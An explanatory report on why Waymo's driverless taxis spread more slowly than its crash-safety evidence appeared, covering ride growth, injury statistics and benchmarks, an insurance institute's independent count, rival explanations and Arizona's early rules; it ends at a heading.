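# Why driverless taxis spread years after the safety evidence, and what drove their growth

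## Driverless rides since 2020 and the delay to be explained

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver inside. Passengers order one through an app, much as they would an Uber. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened a driverless service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Waymo is by far the largest operator in the United States, where Tesla and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox run smaller services. The search company Baidu runs a large service in China.

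By late 2023 Waymo had published evidence that its cars injured people less often than human drivers, by a margin too wide to be due to chance. It was then giving about 10,000 rides a week, or slightly more, and did not pass 500,000 until March 2026. If the cars were already safer, why did they take more than two years to spread? Part of the answer depends on how one counts the rides and the years.

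### What makes a taxi driverless

Engineers and regulators sort driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, as defined by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, which covers most driver-assistance systems on sale in ordinary cars, software steers, brakes and accelerates while a human watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 4, the software does all the driving within set places and conditions, without a human backup in the car. This difference matters when comparing crash records, because a Level 2 car that goes a million miles without a crash had a person there to correct it. Waymo argues that driver assistance does not simply improve until the driver becomes unnecessary. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company calls that route a "false summit", a lower peak that climbers mistake for the top.

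Driverless operation, which the industry also calls rider-only, means that no human driver is in the car, whether it carries passengers or runs empty. A car with a safety driver, an employee who can take over from the automation, does not qualify even if that employee never touches the controls. Levin noted in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* that in March 2026 most of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin still had such an employee.

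Every Level 4 car is designed for certain roads, areas, speeds and weather, which together make up its operating domain. Waymo expands this domain in stages. It began carrying passengers in Dallas in February 2026, and six months later it was still about to start driverless tests on the city's freeways. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes these tests as the final step before riders get freeway routes. The domain can also shrink. Waymo allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas until November 2026, when California barred its driverless cars from freeways and the company paused freeway rides everywhere (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

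Driverless cars still rely on remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere advise a car that is stuck or unsure but do not drive it. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 161,824 stops with remote help in the third quarter of 2026, using figures from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger service in the state. That is about four stops for every 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT's AgeLab, declines to call this autonomous driving. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), he says the cars are highly automated, with many people working behind the scenes.

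### The count of weekly rides

Waymo reports its growth in paid rides per week, usually when the count passes a round number. The figures for 2023 and August 2024 come from its own announcements. The May 2024 figure comes from Oh, in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Levin gives the figures for April 2025 and March 2026, and Sataua gives the latest.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Growth since the row above | Doubling time |
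|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | about 10,000 | | |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 5 times in 12 months | 5 months |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 2 times in 3 months | 3 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 2.5 times in 8 months | 6 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 2 times in 11 months | 11 months |
| November 2026 | "more than half a million" | no new figure in 8 months | unknown |
| *Target, end of 2026* | *1,000,000* | *2 times in 9 months from March* | *9 months* |

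The doubling time is the number of months elapsed, multiplied by log 2 and divided by the log of the growth factor. For the first interval that is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.609, or about 5.2 months. These figures are rough because they rely on the dates of Waymo's announcements, not the dates when it reached each level. The first row also slightly overstates paid trips. Waymo could not yet charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in May 2023, so some of those 10,000 trips were probably free.

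Waymo's weekly rides grew fastest in percentage terms in the summer of 2024. That rate has slowed since, but the number of weekly rides added each month has risen. Waymo added about 17,000 weekly rides per month between May and August 2024, 19,000 per month from then until April 2025, and 23,000 per month over the following eleven months, to March 2026. Percentage growth slowed because total weekly rides grew faster than the monthly additions.

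Growth over that last interval was uneven. In early February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*), which implies a doubling time of about 14 months since the previous April. Seven weeks later the weekly total was 500,000. Waymo's openings in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February would account for some of the jump, and "more than 400,000" may have understated the earlier total. Hong also gives 15 million rides for 2025, an average of about 290,000 a week, which fits the series reasonably well.

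Weekly ride totals after March are harder to establish. The Miami Herald was still reporting 500,000 weekly trips that May. In July, Alphabet's chief executive mentioned a new Waymo vehicle but gave no ride total (Pichai 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Alphabet left the number out again in October. FutureSearch nonetheless estimates that rides had reached between 550,000 and 700,000 a week by late November. It bases this largely on weekly driverless miles, which had risen by about half since the second quarter. But miles are an unreliable guide to rides. In California, by Hubbard's count, Waymo drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides.

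California's ride counts also make the lower half of that range seem the safer guess. Waymo gave about 330,000 weekly rides there at its April peak and about 357,000 in September. For the national total to have risen from 500,000 to 700,000, weekly rides in the other states would have had to double, from roughly 170,000 to 340,000, which new cities make possible. The doubling time since March would be nearly five years at 550,000 weekly rides and about 16 months at 700,000, and either would be the slowest growth in the series.

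Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in February that she expected a million paid rides a week within the year, according to Oh. That target now looks out of reach. Meeting it required Waymo to double its weekly rides in nine months, but its last doubling had taken eleven. FutureSearch gives a one-in-ten chance that Alphabet will report more than 880,000 weekly rides at its next earnings call, in early 2027.

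### How far this is mass adoption

Waymo's half a million rides a week, about 50 a minute, are few compared with the rest of the industry. Uber reported about 3.5 billion trips worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, or some 270 million a week, which is roughly 540 for every Waymo ride. A like-for-like comparison would be more favorable to Waymo, because Uber's total includes food deliveries and dozens of countries where Waymo does not operate. Even within the US, JPMorgan's analysts, whom Oh cites, expect Waymo to hold only 7% of the ride-share market by 2030, though they add that this could prove conservative. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which contains Waymo and several unrelated businesses, brought in 0.29% of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, by Hong's figures.

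Waymo's share of the market is larger in the cities it serves. The research firm YipitData estimated that by spring 2025 Waymo was taking about a quarter of ride-hailing spending within its San Francisco service area, less than two years after it started charging for driverless rides there. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing alone does not prove that Waymo caused the drop.

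"Mass adoption" describes parts of San Francisco from about 2025, but not yet the country as a whole. The national total depends both on how many places have driverless taxis and on how many people choose them where they are available. Waymo ran commercial services in three cities at the start of 2025 and in 15 by October 2026. People in other American cities still could not use Waymo where they lived, whatever they thought of the crash data.

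### How long the delay was

The date of the safety evidence is also uncertain, because it depends on how severe the injuries being counted are. In December 2023 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported, from 7.1 million driverless miles, that the company's cars had injury crashes at a rate about 85% below the benchmark for human drivers on comparable roads. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that a gap at least that wide would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the two rates were equal. Serious injuries are much rarer, so Waymo's researchers did not report a significant reduction in those until May 2025, when they had data from 56.7 million miles.

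It is hardest to say when the safety evidence was independently confirmed. One possible date is December 2024, when a study by the insurer Swiss Re found far fewer liability claims against Waymo's cars than against human drivers. However, Waymo employees co-wrote that study, and the two companies had published a smaller one of the same kind in September 2023. The table uses the 2024 study as a middle case, between the more lenient option of accepting the 2023 study and the stricter option of waiting for one by researchers with no tie to Waymo.

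| Evidence taken as convincing | Until 100,000 rides a week (August 2024) | Until 500,000 rides a week (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| First significant injury result (December 2023) | 8 months | 27 months |
| Larger insurance-claims study (December 2024) | rides came 4 months before | 15 months |
| First significant serious-injury result (May 2025) | rides came 9 months before | 10 months |

The delay ranges from more than two years to less than zero, depending on what evidence counts as sufficient and how many rides count as widespread use. Proof about rare crashes requires a great many miles, and therefore a sizeable fleet, so a stricter standard of evidence requires a larger service. If the standard is serious-injury data, much of the growth had to come before the proof. The delay is long only if the December 2023 result was sufficient and widespread use means 500,000 rides or more.

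### The rival explanations

People who think there was a real delay disagree about its binding constraint, meaning the limit that had to be relaxed for the number of rides to rise at a given time and place. The constraint may have differed between Phoenix in 2021 and New York in 2026, and several of the people below would accept more than one of these explanations.

Reimer stresses public trust. He told Sataua that people expect a robot to be better than a human, so a company that wants to expand needs cars that are "magnitudes safer" than human drivers, not just as safe or modestly safer. He also thinks companies have made the problem worse by presenting the technology as finished, and would earn more trust by being open about its limits. Surveys give this view some support. In early 2025, the motoring association AAA found that only 13% of American drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle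 enough to ride in one.

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argued in *The New York Times* in December 2025 that the obstacle to driverless cars is political. He compared Waymo's record to a medical trial in which a treatment works so well that doctors stop early and offer it to everyone. He held that the evidence was already good enough, and that officials holding driverless cars back in cities such as Boston and Washington were prolonging preventable deaths.

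Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, offered a commercial explanation in April 2025. He told investors that Waymo's problem was the price of its cars, which it fits with costly sensors and builds in small numbers, and that a Tesla costs a fraction as much. Musk has an interest in saying so, but Waymo's own conduct suggests that it also regards cars and capital as scarce. It raised $16 billion in February 2026, according to its *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), and borrowed another $5 billion in October. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that the company will use some of the loan to go from 4,000 cars to a planned 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) reports a goal of 8,000 for the end of 2026. In Dallas, Waymo admitted nearly 150,000 riders from an interest list before it opened the service to everyone, perhaps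 because it had more would-be customers than cars, or because it wanted to go slowly for other reasons.

Others think the technology was not ready for wider use. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has scored his own predictions about self-driving cars every year since 2018, has long argued that a dependable service comes many years after a convincing demonstration, because the odd situations that a demonstration avoids occur daily in a real city. California's Department of Motor Vehicles took a similar view of freeway driving in November 2026. After several Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone, it required the company to show that its cars could handle such zones before they returned to the freeway.

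The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general explanation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and the spread of those products through society, and argue that in safety-critical uses the spread is slow, often lagging by decades. Complex models are hard to understand, so testers struggle to anticipate every condition a system will meet, and organizations and laws adapt slowly. If they are right, a gap of two or three years between good crash data and widespread use would be normal, perhaps even short.

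Finally, some researchers doubt that the evidence was as strong as its admirers believed. Reimer points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles in its safety record were driven by cars that differ from those on the road today. A low death rate is also hard to demonstrate. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's cars had covered about 7 million driverless miles when the first significant injury result appeared, and a little over 270 million by June 2026.

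## Waymo's crash record and when it became statistically convincing

The first study to find a significantly lower rate of injury crashes for Waymo than for human drivers was based on only four Waymo crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered the 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of October 2023, three-quarters of them in Phoenix and nearly all the rest in San Francisco. Those four crashes were the only ones that led to a reported injury, while human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance in the same places.

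### How four crashes can be enough

The figure of about 20 comes from multiplying the human benchmark, 2.80 injury crashes per million miles, by Waymo's 7.14 million miles. Kusano and colleagues calculated the benchmark from police records and traffic counts for the counties where Waymo operated, weighting each city by Waymo's mileage there. They counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless service did not then use.

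Crashes are rare and mostly independent of one another, so the number in a given mileage varies around its average in a known way, called the Poisson distribution. If the average is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k crashes is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!. To find how often a fleet with an average of 20 would have four crashes or fewer, add up the probabilities for zero, one, two, three and four:

e^(−20) × (1 + 20 + 200 + 1,333 + 6,667) ≈ 0.000017

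A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have a record this good by chance about 2 times in 100,000. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 5,000 in 100,000.

Four crashes are enough to show that Waymo's rate was lower, but not to estimate the reduction precisely. The best estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 96%, and one crash more or less changes it noticeably. In December 2023, Waymo (2023) announced an 85% reduction, which corresponds to three crashes. The version that a journal later accepted includes four. Waymo had reported one of them to the government as of "unknown" severity, although its description mentioned someone going to the hospital.

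Most of the statistical evidence came from San Francisco, where human drivers have injury crashes so often that they would have had about ten in the 1.76 million miles Waymo drove. Waymo had one. In Phoenix, human drivers would also have had about ten over Waymo's 5.34 million miles, and Waymo had three. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so Waymo could not yet show a significant reduction in injury crashes in the city where it had run a public service for three years. Its first million driverless miles, most of them in Phoenix, had passed without a reported injury, but human drivers would have had only about two injury crashes over that distance, and at that rate there is about a one in six chance of having none.

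Rarer outcomes take more miles to test. If a fleet's true rate of a certain kind of crash equals the benchmark, its probability of having none is e^(−λ), where λ is the number expected over its mileage. That probability drops below 5% once λ reaches 3, so even a fleet with no such crashes needs a mileage of about 3 divided by the benchmark rate to show that its rate is lower.

| Outcome | Human benchmark per million miles | Miles needed if none occur |
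|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 2.80 | 1.1 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Fatal crash, surface streets only | 0.022 | 135 million |
| Deaths, all US roads | 0.011 | 275 million |

The last row is the 2016 estimate by Kalra and Paddock at RAND. Its figure is twice the one above because they counted deaths per mile on all roads, including freeways, while Waymo's researchers count vehicles involved in fatal crashes on surface streets. Under Waymo's method, a two-car crash with one death counts twice. All four rows are best cases, which assume the fleet has no crashes of the relevant kind. After one such crash, the fleet must drive far enough that human drivers would have had 4.7 of them, and after two, far enough that they would have had 6.3.

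### What counts as a crash

Counting human crashes is harder than counting Waymo's. Since 2021 a federal rule, the Standing General Order, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Until NHTSA raised the threshold in June 2025, a company operating Level 4 cars had to report contact that caused even trivial damage. Waymo had 73 such incidents in its first 7.14 million miles. In 63 of them, the car was in traffic and touched something. About half of these changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, 15 probably led to a police report, and four involved an injury.

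Human drivers report far fewer of their crashes than Waymo does. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone are never reported to police. Comparing Waymo's federal reports with police records therefore counts nearly every Waymo crash, however minor, but only the human crashes that police were told about. Kusano and colleagues find this mistake in a 2024 conference paper by the engineering professor Missy Cummings, who had concluded that Waymo crashed about four times as often as people do. They get the same multiple by dividing Waymo's 16.5 contacts per million miles in San Francisco by the national police-reported rate of 4.1. When they count only police-reported crashes for both and use local human rates, Waymo's rate is 55% lower.

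Waymo's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human rate must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles. In 2022, human drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using 1.9 as the benchmark makes human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

Researchers have no agreed benchmark for minor collisions. A University of Michigan team put recording equipment in ride-hailing cars in San Francisco and found 64.9 contacts per million miles. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), calculated a rate of 15.5 from crash reports that ride-hailing companies had given the California Public Utilities Commission. They found a rate of 14.1 for Waymo over its first million or so driverless miles in the city, and a higher rate for its rival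 Cruise. Waymo's rate was 9% below the human rate based on company reports and far below the Michigan team's. Chen and Shladover ran no significance test on so few miles, and Kusano and colleagues drew no conclusion about minor crashes.

Injury crashes are easier to compare because people report them more often, but the benchmark still has to be corrected for unreported ones. Police records alone give 1.92 injury crashes per million miles, and adding the estimated 32% that go unreported raises the rate to 2.80. Without this correction, human drivers would have had about 14 injury crashes rather than 20, and the probability of four or fewer would be 0.2%, still well below the threshold for significance. The result stops being significant only when compared with an uncorrected national average, which includes many roads far quieter than San Francisco's.

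### Insurance claims and later mileage

Waymo's only injury result before December 2023 came that September, in a study with Swiss Re, its research partner since 2022 (Waymo, 2023). The study compared liability claims from 3.8 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same zip codes. Liability claims seek payment from whoever is responsible for the harm, so this method mostly excludes crashes in which another driver hits a stopped Waymo. Waymo had no bodily-injury claims, compared with about four expected at the human rate, and 76% fewer property-damage claims. A fleet that averaged four injury claims over that distance would have none about 2% of the time, so the injury result was also statistically significant, though only just.

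In December 2024, the two companies repeated the comparison with 25.3 million miles of driving and found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims and 88% fewer property-damage claims. This time they also compared Waymo with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars are new and well equipped, so part of their advantage might have come from the vehicle rather than the automated driving. The reductions were almost as large against the newer cars, at 90% and 86%.

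*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and several of the same colleagues, reported the first statistically significant reduction in serious injuries, 85% relative to the human benchmark over 56.7 million miles. Among the 11 crash types studied, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest improvement.

Waymo now keeps a running comparison with human drivers on its website. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles and had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark, three instead of an expected 58. They had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, about 180 instead of more than 1,000. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and seven with pedestrians, against 93. The reduction was smallest for rear-end collisions, with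 88 against an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of its cars' injury crashes.

The estimated reduction in injuries has hardly changed since 2023. It was 80% then, based on four crashes, and is now 82%, based on 38 times as many miles. A regulator who accepted the 2023 study would have relied on very few crashes, but later data supported its conclusion.

### The insurance institute's own count

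Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote all of these studies. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own count, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The paper accounts for unreported crashes by removing from Waymo's record the crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than by estimating how many human crashes are missing from police records.

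The three researchers began with the 1,692 reports that all companies had filed under the Standing General Order from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's written account and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" They tried to disregard the expensive sensors and the company name on the car, since a driverless car may need towing after a scratch that disables a sensor. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which biases the count against the driverless cars.

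That left 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymos. The researchers could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage data. Over the same years and in the same urban areas, human drivers had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
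|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, based on 14 crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, though that difference was not quite statistically significant.

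Austin looks like an exception only because the sample is tiny. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes in Waymo's 555,000 miles there, and Waymo's cars had two. The data are consistent with a crash rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, and it reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark.

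Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the weak point of their method is judging what a reasonable person would report. Companies write the crash accounts, often vaguely and with passages blacked out. But the judgment would have to be badly wrong to overturn the result. Waymo's driverless cars would have needed 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the three researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss 139 of the 308 crashes they left out. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model grade the same kind of federal report against a written standard. On a comparable set of incidents, the model classed 26.8% as possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the institute's researchers. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would be about 60% below the human one instead of 68%.

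### Why San Francisco gives both 35% and 90%

Teoh and colleagues find 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes there. Both figures can be right because they measure different outcomes against different benchmarks.

Much of the gap comes from which crashes are counted. For injury crashes alone, the institute's figures are 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a reduction of about 76%. The 35% also includes crashes that only damaged property, and California's records of those are incomplete because the state database is only required to include crashes with injuries. In the institute's data, 53% of human crash involvements around San Francisco had an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. This is probably because many minor crashes around San Francisco never reached the database, which makes the human rate for all crashes look too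 low.

The rest of the gap, from 76% to 90%, comes from the benchmark. Waymo's figure for human drivers in San Francisco is more than five times the institute's.

| Benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| IIHS: whole urban area, including Oakland | 1.27 |
| Kusano and colleagues: San Francisco County only | 3.98 |
| The same, corrected for unreported crashes | 5.82 |
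| Waymo, June 2026: also weighted toward the streets where its cars drive most | 6.71 |

The choice of area matters most, because using the city proper instead of the whole urban area triples the crash rate. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area because federal mileage data are reported that way, but Waymo's cars drove almost entirely within the city proper, where streets are denser and crashes more frequent. Waymo's benchmark is closer to the driving its cars did, but it relies on a national correction for unreported crashes that may not fit California.

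Waymo counts its own crashes more broadly than the institute does. It includes any crash in which someone alleges an injury, while Teoh and colleagues exclude, for example, a case in which a person complained of pain and then left. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67 by its own count and 0.31 by theirs, although the periods differ. Comparing Waymo's higher count with the institute's lower human benchmark would be unfair to Waymo, but would still show a 47% reduction.

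### Objections to the record

Waymo's role is a reason for doubt, and the institute's study removes only part of that doubt. Teoh and colleagues chose the method and the human data themselves, but they used Waymo's published mileage and Waymo's accounts of its crashes. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist of good practice for such studies. The published mileage would have to be about three times the true figure to erase a 68% reduction, and California regulators collect mileage separately. Hiding injury crashes would mean breaking a federal order, and another driver, a pedestrian or a passenger would usually have witnessed the crash. The written accounts deserve more suspicion about who hit whom. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle. The language model's reading of the companies'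 descriptions matched in only seven. This discrepancy affects conclusions about blame much more than the total number of crashes.

Critics also object that the benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not by itself make a car "safe". The right benchmark depends on the question. A city deciding whether driverless cars would reduce injuries on its streets should compare them with the people who drive there now, including the bad drivers. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an Uber needs a comparison with sober professional drivers, but the evidence for that is thin, and the ride-hailing figures for San Francisco conflict. Nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. Still, bad drivers could explain the whole 68% difference only if they caused more than two-thirds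 of all human crashes while driving hardly any of the miles.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison of injury rates. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the institute's sample had nobody aboard. Jang found that 66% of crashes above a certain severity injured someone when the car was human-driven, compared with 28% for all driverless cars and 44% for driverless cars with passengers. Empty seats therefore explained about 42% of the difference between human-driven and driverless cars. Because that difference is only in how harmful a crash is once it happens, this does not mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage disappears. In the institute's data, if the empty Waymos had hurt people as often as the occupied ones did, the 81% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to roughly 74%. Airbag data provide another check, since a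 Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, the same as its reported reduction in injury crashes.

Injuries avoided because a robotaxi was empty still count as a safety benefit. But empty miles also add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues point out that if robotaxis add enough of it, the total number of crashes could rise even while the rate per mile falls. Waymo replies that total driving would have to increase by more than 80% for that to happen. This figure assumes that the added miles are as risky as human driving. At Waymo's own crash rate, the increase would have to be larger.

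The studies leave freeways out of both the human and the Waymo figures, which keeps the comparison fair but limits it to surface streets. About 22% of human drivers' police-reported crash involvements in these areas happen on freeways, where collisions are likely to occur at higher speeds. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison, so when California barred its driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, the company had no published crash comparison to defend that part of its service.

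Reimer's point about changing software is harder to dismiss than Waymo suggests, because a cumulative average is a poor measure of the latest version's safety. Waymo answers that recent miles dominate the total, and more than 80% of the 271 million do date from after the end of 2024. The steady results also suggest that updates have not made the cars worse overall. But Waymo could drive millions of miles before a fault in a new update became clear in its injury statistics. It usually has about seven injury crashes in 10 million miles. An update that doubled the rate would produce about 13, close to the smallest increase that a test could distinguish from chance. Waymo relies on simulation and internal review to approve each release, and can use crash rates only afterwards to check whether the approvals were sound.

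Teoh and colleagues also say their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to open. So far, Waymo's rate of injury crashes is lower than the human benchmark in all five areas for which it publishes data. Its rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the percentage reductions vary mainly because the benchmark does. But the comparison leaves out ten of Waymo's 15 commercial cities, and none of the five areas it covers gets much snow.

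### Deaths

The evidence is weakest for deaths, the outcome people most want to know about. The institute's study found no fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos through 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles, so they would have been expected to have only 1.1 in the 50 million miles Waymo drove. At that rate, there is about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

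By June 2026 the expected number had grown to six. Waymo does not publish its number of fatal crashes, saying that it has driven too few miles for a significant result. However, its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths and contains only three crashes, so at most three were fatal, unless Waymo left out a case because it could not obtain the police report. At least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymos by the end of 2025. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed him. Neither death appears to have been the Waymo's fault, but both should be counted because the human benchmark also includes deaths regardless of fault.

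Waymo has had two or three fatal crashes where human drivers would have had six, which is encouraging but not statistically significant. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time and three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo must have passed RAND's 275 million miles soon after June 2026, but Kalra and Paddock's figure assumed no deaths, so passing it does not make the result significant. Based on the human rate for surface streets, Waymo would need about 285 million miles to reach significance if it has had two fatal crashes and about 350 million if it has had three, provided that no more occur.

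Other evidence makes a lower death rate likely. Deaths mostly come from the same kinds of crash as serious injuries, which have fallen by 95%, and Waymo's cars obey speed limits and have no drunk drivers. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, near Phoenix, in simulation and replaced each driver with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a company's simulation of its own product, so it is weaker evidence than miles on the road. As of the end of 2026, Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but nobody has yet shown this at the usual standard of proof.

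### Miles that only deployment could supply

Waymo could not have produced this evidence before it put driverless cars on public roads. Test miles with a safety driver do not count as evidence, because nobody can tell how the automation would have performed without the driver. In 2022 Waymo drove about 524,000 driverless miles. At that pace, the 7.14 million miles behind the crash study of December 2023 would have taken nearly 14 years. Waymo drove 9.1 million miles in 2023, after expanding in Phoenix and San Francisco, and 40 million in 2024. Officials and passengers in those cities had to accept the cars based on simulations, tests and Waymo's internal safety reviews, before crash statistics could confirm their decision.

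Some delay was therefore unavoidable while Waymo accumulated miles. For injuries of any kind, that delay was over by the end of 2023. For serious injuries, even a record with none could not have been statistically significant before about 14 million miles. Waymo reached that mileage in the first half of 2024, and its researchers published the result about a year later. Independent confirmation took longer, though mileage was no longer the obstacle. The institute's data end in December 2024, but its study appeared in July 2026, four months after Waymo passed 500,000 rides a week and after three people had read hundreds of crash reports. They call this method unsustainable and ask NHTSA to collect mileage from every company and keep one clean record per crash.

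The same problem arises in every city that requires local evidence of safety. At Austin's human rate of 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would need to drive more than 900,000 driverless miles there without an injury crash to show a significant reduction, or about 1.5 million miles with one. If a city will not allow driverless cars until they have a safe record on its own streets, Waymo cannot build that record, because it needs the city's permission to drive those miles.

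## Phoenix: early permission and slow growth

Arizona never required Waymo to show a safe driving record in the state. From March 2018, a company could run cars on public roads with nobody inside after sending officials a written statement. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. Its driverless cars covered only 74,000 miles in the area that year, about as far as an average American drives in six years, compared with 20.9 million miles in 2024. State law hardly changed between those years, so something else must explain the slow start.

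### Arizona's rules

Arizona Governor Doug Ducey signed an order in August 2015 telling state agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, a licensed person had to monitor each car, but the state required little else. When Uber moved its test cars from California to Arizona in December 2016, the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that the state required no special permits or licenses.

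Ducey's second order, in March 2018, allowed cars with nobody inside. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safe Testing Regulations* lists the conditions. The company had to state in writing that the car met all applicable laws, the car had to stop safely if the automation failed, and the state could withdraw permission from anyone who broke the rules. Later that month, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe. GBH (2018), a Boston public broadcaster, reported that the death had brought scrutiny to Arizona's welcome of self-driving car companies. The state kept its approach, and in 2021 the legislature wrote much of the 2018 order into law, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

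To charge fares, Waymo needed the same permit as other ride-hailing companies. It applied on January 12, 2018, and the state approved the application 12 days later, according to Roads & Bridges' *Waymo to launch ride-hailing service with autonomous vehicles* (2018).

### From invited riders to an open service

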